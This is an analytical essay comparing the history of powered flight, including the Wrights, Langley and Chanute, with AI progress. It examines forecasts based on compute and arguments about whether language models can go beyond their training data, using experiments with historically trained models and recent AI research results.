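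Samuel Langley had a far better engine than the Wrights. His assistant Charles Manly rebuilt a car-maker's unreliable design into an engine whose power-to-weight ratio was the best in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. It weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, not counting the cooling water. Langley also had $50,000 from the War Department, while the Wrights paid for their work from a bicycle business that earned at most about $3,000 a year. In the University of Houston's *Ahead of its Time*, the engineer John Lienhard describes Langley as the man everyone expected to win.

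Langley built his full-sized Aerodrome by enlarging the unpiloted models that had flown in 1896. The National Air and Space Museum, in a text reproduced as *Langley Aerodrome A*, calls this "a grave error" because the models' structure, aerodynamics and controls did not suit a machine of that size. On Verticality's *Samuel Langley’s Aerodrome* explains that the pilot could point the nose up or down and left or right, but could not level the wings if one side dropped. Years earlier, Langley had warned Maxim that some unknown factor "relating to size only" might make a large machine fail.

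The Aerodrome is an imperfect test of power without control, because it may never have been tested fairly. Monash University's chronology records that in October 1903 it snagged on its launching gear and plunged into the river. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, a rival of the Wrights, flew a restored Aerodrome from the water to show that it could have flown. It stayed up for no more than five seconds at a time on 35 horsepower, according to *A Quick Comparison*, on a website about the Wrights. But by then the engine had lost a third of its power, and the floats had added 320 pounds.

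The Wrights treated the engine as the easy part. Hobbs writes in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that they had identified control as the basic problem of flight, so they practised on gliders and left the engine until last. In September 1901 Wilbur told a meeting of engineers that people already knew how to build engines light enough for flight. He said several builders had made motors weighing only nine pounds per horsepower.

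By the end of 1902 the brothers could control a glider in three ways. A small wing at the front raised or lowered the nose, a rudder swung it left or right, and twisting the main wings made one side lift more than the other. They calculated from their wind-tunnel measurements that an aeroplane needed only 8 horsepower and could carry an engine of up to 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower, according to *The Power to Fly* from Mac's Motor City Garage. When no manufacturer offered a suitable engine, they built one themselves, and the figures in *1903 Engine* show that it met both requirements. Their propellers were also more efficient than Maxim's, giving about 11 pounds of thrust per horsepower compared with his 6.

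### What Chanute thought was missing

Chanute's estimates formed part of a list of ten problems that he thought inventors had to solve. He judged about half of them nearly solved by 1894:

- how strongly air resists and supports a wing
- the engine
- the choice between propellers and other means of driving the machine
- the kind of machine
- the size of its wings

He was less sure about materials. That left balance, steering, taking off and landing.

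The engine had long seemed the hardest problem in flight. But by 1894 Maxim and the Australian inventor Lawrence Hargrave had built steam engines weighing between 8 and 11 pounds per horsepower, which Chanute thought light enough for a start. Chanute now considered balance the most important and difficult problem, because almost every practical trial had failed for lack of it. He recommended learning to balance in gliders powered only by the wind.

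Chanute held the same view a few years later, when he wrote in *Experiments in Flying* that it was "still premature to apply an artificial motor". By then he had supervised about a thousand glides on the shore of Lake Michigan. He reported that Otto Lilienthal had tried to add a motor in 1895, found that it made his glider much harder to handle, and gone back to gliding. Percy Pilcher, an English engineer, had built an engine and propeller for his own glider before he was killed in 1899, when the glider's tail collapsed.

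So the best-informed observer of the time thought the engine had stopped being the main obstacle nine years before the Wrights flew. In those years, the Wrights mostly added control, along with better wings and propellers.

### Did the engine set the decade?

Kokotajlo can accept nearly all of this. He says that insight decided who would fly first, and the Wrights' work on control is the sort of insight he means. Nine years is also not far from the few years that Shorty allows for working out the details. Even without the Wrights, somebody would probably have flown before 1910. Alberto Santos-Dumont made the first aeroplane flights in Europe in 1906. His machine needed about 50 horsepower to cover 220 metres in a straight line. A year earlier, Wilbur Wright had circled for 24 miles with much less power. This fits the claim that extra power lets a cruder design succeed.

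Chanute's career also supports Kokotajlo, though less obviously. He collected material on flight until 1874, then put it away because it was distracting him from his work. He returned to it fourteen years later, partly because of progress in "artificial motors approximating those of the birds in relative lightness". Better engines may therefore have led to the work on control by persuading serious engineers that flight was worth their time.

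The comparison with bird muscle is much weaker. Chanute thought that a bird's flight muscles produce one horsepower for every 20 pounds in ordinary flight, and one for every 5 or 6 pounds in the short burst of takeoff. By the first figure, engines matched birds no later than 1868, the year of Stringfellow's prize-winning steam engine, and flight took another 35 years. The Wrights' engine still fell short of birds by the second figure. Kokotajlo remarks that doubling or halving the figure for birds would leave his graph looking much the same. That may be true of a graph covering many decades, but the choice of figure can still move the forecast by a generation.

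A fixed-wing aeroplane also does not need an engine as powerful for its weight as a bird's muscles. The engine could weigh up to 50 pounds per horsepower according to Chanute's table, and up to 25 according to the Wrights' calculation. The power needed for flight depends on the design, so engineers could reach the threshold by improving either the engine or the wings and propellers.

Powered flight needed both a light engine and control, so it had to wait for whichever came last. Chanute and Wilbur Wright both said that was control. But one case can't show how much each delayed flight, because engines improved during the same years as the rest of aeronautics. Between 1888 and 1903, engines became several times lighter per horsepower, Langley measured the lift on plates, Lilienthal made his glides, and the Wrights built their wind tunnel. If engines had stayed at 60 pounds per horsepower,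 perhaps nobody would have done the other work.

Other cases would help test the argument, and fusion power is a difficult one for Shorty. The Sun shows that fusion is possible, and temperature is an obvious key variable. Experimenters made plasmas hotter than the centre of the Sun in the 1970s, yet there is still no fusion power station. The Sun's temperature turned out to be the wrong milestone, because the Sun fuses its fuel very slowly and produces so much power only by being enormous. Flight may also be an unusually easy problem, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-like intelligence evolved once.

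Kokotajlo calls the precedent "weak evidence". He would like someone to study many cases in which people tried to build something nature had already produced. He thinks that if flight turned out to be typical, that would be strong evidence for his side.

### From engines to computers

| Flight | Language models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power per pound | Compute per dollar | Well |
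| Wings, which turn power into lift | The transformer and pretraining, which turn compute into lower loss | Fairly well |
| Control | Reinforcement learning, and tools that expose mistakes | Loosely |
| Gliders, for learning control without an engine | Nothing | – |
| A calculation of how much power is enough | Nothing | – |

The comparison in the first row, between engine power and computing power, is the strongest. Aeroplane builders benefited from engines that other people were improving for cars, and AI developers benefited from chips that other people were improving for video games. But an aeroplane has to lift its own engine, so it can't fly without a certain amount of power. A developer with less compute can still train a model, though it will be worse.

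Control is harder to match to a feature of language models. A pilot keeps an aeroplane level by correcting small disturbances before they grow. Language models likewise do best on long tasks when a proof checker, or a habit of checking learned in training, catches their errors early. The similarity is real but limited, because the Wrights knew exactly which three movements they had to control, whereas nobody has such a list for reasoning.

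The Wrights could spend years learning to control gliders, which fly by gravity, before they needed an engine. AI developers had no equivalent of the glider, because reinforcement learning on hard problems had to wait for large pretrained models. Compute therefore had to come first in AI, which favours the argument for scale.

Shorty has less reason to be confident because nobody can calculate how low a model's loss must go for it to reason about a given subject. Before anyone had flown, Chanute could work out roughly how light an engine had to be, and the Wrights could calculate the power they needed to within a few horsepower. Scaling laws let developers predict the loss of a larger model, whereas Langley could not predict how a larger Aerodrome would perform. But developers can't use them to work out what loss is low enough for reasoning, and the size of the brain is only a rough substitute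 for that calculation.

### The forecast since 2021

Whether developers have passed Kokotajlo's milestone depends on the measure, which he deliberately left open. By Moravec's figure, a brain running for 30 years performs about 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about three times as many, and training Chinchilla in 2022 took about six times as many. Published models are still far from the milestone in size, however, because a network a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would have 175 trillion parameters. Developers have instead used their compute to train smaller networks on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

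If total compute is the right measure, Shorty's forecast has held up well so far. Within about six years of passing the milestone, language models were proving famous conjectures and completing software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. Kokotajlo said that sufficiently powerful research tools would count as transformative even without human-level ability at everything, and models that write most of the leading companies' code are at least close to that. But models have had little visible effect on GDP or employment, so a strict reader could still call the forecast unfulfilled. Longs's view that the milestone had little to do with the date looks weaker than it did in 2021.

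The record doesn't show that compute was the last missing ingredient, just as the Wrights' success doesn't show that engines were. The large gains from 2024 onward came with a new method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which arrived a few years after the compute did. Shorty would call this method one of the details, while a sceptic would call it the equivalent of flight control, and the order of events is consistent with both views.

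Kokotajlo took data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example, as his test case for a good objection. The best argument he could sketch against himself was that AI that runs companies or designs chips must learn as quickly as people do, because the world changes and mistakes are expensive. Larger networks do learn from less data, the argument continues, but the trend is too slow to catch up with people, and decades of research had not closed the gap. He found this plausible but wasn't convinced, because he suspected that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as well that aeroplanes needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that working out how to control them would take decades.

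His suspicion was right in mathematics. Models trained on far more text than any mathematician could read have still produced new proofs, much as aeroplanes fly while burning far more energy than birds. In late 2021, a program called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games from about two hours of play each, and scored better on average than human players with the same practice. The harder part of the objection, which no amount of checkable mathematics can test, concerns jobs like running a company, where each mistake costs money and the next year's problems may look different.

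## Whether a language model in 1900 would have ruled out flight

The history of flight also supplies an argument against language models. Management scholars Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that people can form theories that go beyond the available evidence, while a language model can only restate what others have written. Their main example is the Wright brothers. If they are right, a model trained on everything published by 1900 would have advised the Wrights to give up, and a larger model would have written more fluently but given the same advice.

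### The model of 1633

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. Its training text includes every scientific work written up to then. The works of Aristotle and Ptolemy and the popular textbooks all put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and they vastly outnumber those of Copernicus. Felin and Holweg predict that the model's answers would describe Galileo's view as delusional and would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which many educated people admired.

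On their account, a model learns which words tend to occur together, so it states a claim as true if people repeat it often enough. It makes true statements only because people happened to write the true claim more often than the false one, and it cannot run an experiment to check.

They write that "No rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight". A Bayesian is someone who adjusts the strength of a belief to the evidence. They don't imagine a language model in 1900, but the argument extends easily to one because they think AI works on the same principle.

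### Beliefs that outrun the data

Felin and Holweg use the term *data-belief symmetry* for believing something exactly as strongly as the evidence warrants. In a *data-belief asymmetry*, the belief is stronger than the data supports, or even contradicts it. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, as in conspiracy theories. Felin and Holweg point out that it can also be useful, because it may lead someone to look for evidence that doesn't exist yet.

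Wilbur Wright wrote to Chanute in May 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". (Felin and Holweg mistakenly say he wrote this to Langley in 1899.) In Felin and Holweg's account, this belief led the brothers to ask what makes flight work, and they identified three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They watched how birds hold their wings in a turn, whereas Le Conte had looked at how much birds weigh. They also studied Lilienthal's records to learn what had gone wrong, when other people took his death as evidence against flight. Their wind tunnel gave them data on lift that nobody had published.

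Felin and Holweg conclude that prediction from past data can't replace this process, because somebody needs a theory to know what to measure. In a footnote, they limit their claims to AI up to the time of writing and say that future systems might mimic or replicate the kind of reasoning they consider human. They also admit that they chose flight because the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time.

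### What the evidence supported in 1900

The Wrights' belief in flight contradicted famous scientists more clearly than the evidence did. By 1900 Maxim's machine had lifted itself off its rails, and Langley's model and Lilienthal's gliders had flown. Opinion was also divided. After London's aeronautical exhibition of 1868, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reported that many scientific writers answered with an "emphatic negative", but that belief in flight was gaining ground. A journal called *Flying* first appeared in January 1901, and its first picture showed Langley, according to the University of Houston.

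Felin and Holweg make the consensus against flight look firmer than it was by including a famous sentence about flying machines that is attributed to Kelvin, though nobody has traced it to him. They may have repeated the attribution because it is common, as a language model might.

A good Bayesian weighs failures and quotations instead of just counting them. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that large flying machines are possible, then learns of 100 failed attempts. Early inventors had no suitable engine, so each failure was almost as likely if flight was possible as if it was impossible, say 99% as likely. Together the failures multiply the odds by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which lowers the probability from 50% to 27%. If Maxim's lift-off was ten times likelier if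 large machines can fly than if they can't, it raises the probability to 79%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rational Bayesian could have taken flight seriously.

The brothers also adjusted their beliefs to their data. When their 1901 glider disappointed them, Wilbur thought flight was fifty years away, and their confidence returned as their measurements improved. Felin and Holweg measure a belief by someone's willingness to act on it, but that willingness also depends on what there is to gain. Someone who gives a project a 10% chance may sensibly try it if success would be valuable enough. A machine would not need irrational faith in flight to do what the Wrights did, but it would need a reason to try something unlikely and the means to do it.

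### Whether a model repeats the most frequent claim

A pretrained model predicts what is likely to come next in a particular context, which may differ from the most common claim overall. Suppose 95% of the passages about the heavens in 1633 put the Earth at the centre. A well-trained model completing a sentence about the Earth's place, with no other context, should then give the Earth-centred answer about 95% of the time. But after a page of Galileo's own prose, it should go on defending a moving Earth, because that is how such pages continued.

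*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024) illustrates this with Claude 3 Sonnet. The model's first answer was that an ordinary table isn't conscious. When the prompt described the model as a creative scientist who liked to explain unexpected phenomena, its output speculated that a table might have some rudimentary awareness. So a model can express unpopular ideas, but the same prompt could produce a defence of astrology. Felin and Holweg ask the harder question of how a model could distinguish Galileo's unpopular idea from a worthless one.

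Reinforcement learning partly addresses this objection, because it rewards answers that pass a check, however rare they are in the training text. Felin and Holweg wrote mainly about next-word prediction. They cited François Chollet's grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test of whether AI can solve problems it hasn't seen before, and said that the models of the time relied on memorised answers. Leading models now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

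No such check was available for Galileo's claim. The phases of Venus, which he saw in 1610, ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. A moving Earth should cause a slight yearly shift of the stars, but astronomers did not measure one until 1838. A careful reasoner in 1633 could have rejected Galileo's view without merely following the majority.

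### An experiment with old astronomy

The closest real test of the 1633 case is in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026). De Bernardis trained a small 110-million-parameter model on general books, after filtering out passages about modern astronomy, and then on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other authors from before Copernicus. The model completed sentences, including one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and a modern language model sorted its 1,680 answers.

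| Answers | Before training on old astronomy | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly Earth-centred | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Mention a moving Earth | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| About astronomy, with no clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A model that simply reproduced the majority view should have become more Earth-centred, but this one became vaguer. It picked up phrases such as "it seems" and "according to" from the old scholars. One completion asserted that "the whole earth moves on its axis", but the text around it made little sense. About 94% of the answers were only partly coherent, and some modern astronomy may have got through the filter. The experiment doesn't show a model reasoning its way to Copernicus's theory, but it doesn't support Felin and Holweg's prediction either.

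De Bernardis also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model that had already learned modern astronomy, on the same set of old books. Its Earth-centred answers rose from 8% to 16%, and its Sun-centred answers fell from 21% to 3%. Earth-centred answers rose almost entirely because the model used old ideas such as celestial spheres and epicycles more often. The share of answers using these ideas grew from 31% to 65%, while about 24% of those answers were Earth-centred both before and after the training. This gives Felin and Holweg some support, since a few hundred steps of training on old books removed most of the model's Sun-centred answers.

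### Models that have read only old texts

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one, TypewriterLM, and compared it with four others. They asked each model about historical events from before its cutoff and gave it multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Past events it knew | Science questions |
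|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 0.2% | 34% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 43% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 56% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the science questions, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 77%. GPT-1900 is the closest match to the imagined model of 1900, but it was correct about only roughly one in eighteen of the events before its training cutoff, so its failure to predict later discoveries is weak evidence about what a strong model would do.

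Michael Hla, who trained GPT-1900, tested whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of experiments that the physics of 1900 could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it usually failed and only imitated the language of its sources. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version was also trained by reinforcement learning on experiments that contradict its physics. People chose those experiments, so the model did not have to identify which results were worth explaining.

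Talkie is the largest of the five, with 260 billion tokens of training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that it predicted descriptions of events less well when the events came after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. They also gave it example programs in Python, a language about sixty years newer than its training text, and it solved a few programming problems with 100 tries at each. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either a single line or small changes to the examples.

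The closest thing to a question about the Wrights is in *Will man ever fly around a moon? (2026)*, where someone asked Talkie the title question. Talkie's answer was that "No one anticipates the possibility" and that the matter was "purely speculative". This is the kind of answer Felin and Holweg would expect, because it bases what is possible on what people anticipate. The answer was also wrong about 1930, since Robert Goddard had discussed sending a rocket to the Moon in 1919. But it is a single answer from a model far weaker than today's.

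Building a stronger model of this kind is difficult because old text is scarce and a larger collection lets in more modern material by accident. Talkie learned from such material that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936. TypewriterLM learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to a series of reports on American minerals that the library had dated 1882, the year the series began. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A fair test would need a capable model and a collection free of later text, and it is hard to get both.

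Another approach is to train a model to anticipate discoveries. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict a later paper's main idea from the earlier papers it built on. A separate model that judges likely citations scored the trained model's ideas above the untrained model's 68% of the time. This suggests that training can push a model beyond restating its sources. But the model was given the right papers to start with, and an idea that is likely to be cited may still be false.

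### The leap to a new theory

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind makes a narrower claim than Felin and Holweg. He accepts that a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not have come up with those assumptions, because Einstein had too few observations to generalise from and premises can't be deduced.

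An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues supports the same conclusion. As 张 describes it, they gave a model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different wrong law for each system. This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a general theory, though the model was specialised for orbits and was not a leading language model.

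Mullainathan was more impressed when an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. He called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, but said it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a harder case for Felin and Holweg, because a great many published papers had assumed the hypothesis. The hypothesis set a limit on how quickly anyone could solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all be met at once. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰. The best methods had reduced this to roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 400 billion for 100 variables.

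Researchers had lowered the base several times, from 2 to about 1.307, but the hypothesis implied that they could never bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The new algorithm takes 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where o(*n*) stands for a function that grows more slowly than *n*, so its base falls below any given number above 1 once *n* is large enough.

Experts had some doubts about the hypothesis. In a 2019 essay, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave it a 70% chance of being true. He gave only 25% to a stronger version, which says that for some related problems no method does much better than trying every combination. Assuming a hypothesis in a paper is also different from claiming that it's true. Still, a model that followed the balance of the literature would have answered that the hypothesis was probably true.

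OpenAI released the refutation with a Lean-checked proof. Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported that one of its internal Claude models had found the core of its own algorithm on 16 October with no human input. These results contradict Felin and Holweg's claim that language models can produce new knowledge only by chance.

However, the models did not need a belief that went beyond the data. If a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being false, searching for a counterexample is a reasonable gamble, and Lean can check whether the search has succeeded. Felin and Holweg could also reply that they rank formulating a problem above solving one, and that two people, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, formulated this one in 1999.

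### Experiments

A computer can check a proof without measuring anything, but checking proofs could not have shown whether the Wrights' wing would lift. One of the published constants they relied on was too high. A very attentive reader in 1901 might have noticed that Langley had found a lower value, but would have needed measurements to know which figure to trust. Language models' success in mathematics therefore does not refute Felin and Holweg's point about experiments.

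The 2024 review of their paper agrees that a model that can't act on its surroundings can't discover anything new about them. But it treats an experiment as a sequence of actions, like the sequence of words in a text, and suggests that a model could learn to choose the next action as well as the next word. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it usually needed fewer actions than the median person, supports this on a small scale. However, a game responds instantly and is easy to restart, while a glider crash could delay the Wrights by weeks.

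Models can also look for evidence they weren't given. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that the model can research an open historical problem from start to finish and form its own hypotheses. This is closer to the Wrights' use of Lilienthal's records than to their wind tunnel work.

张 reports that some research teams are building systems in which AI chooses and plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI forms new hypotheses from the results. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described one such system. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by about 40%.

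In the protein experiments, GPT-5 produced new data and learned from it, which Felin and Holweg thought language models couldn't do. This resembles the Wrights' wind-tunnel tests, but the brothers had worked out themselves that their figures for lift were unreliable, and had built the tunnel to measure new ones. People chose the goal, the measurements and the equipment for the protein experiments before GPT-5 designed its first mixture.
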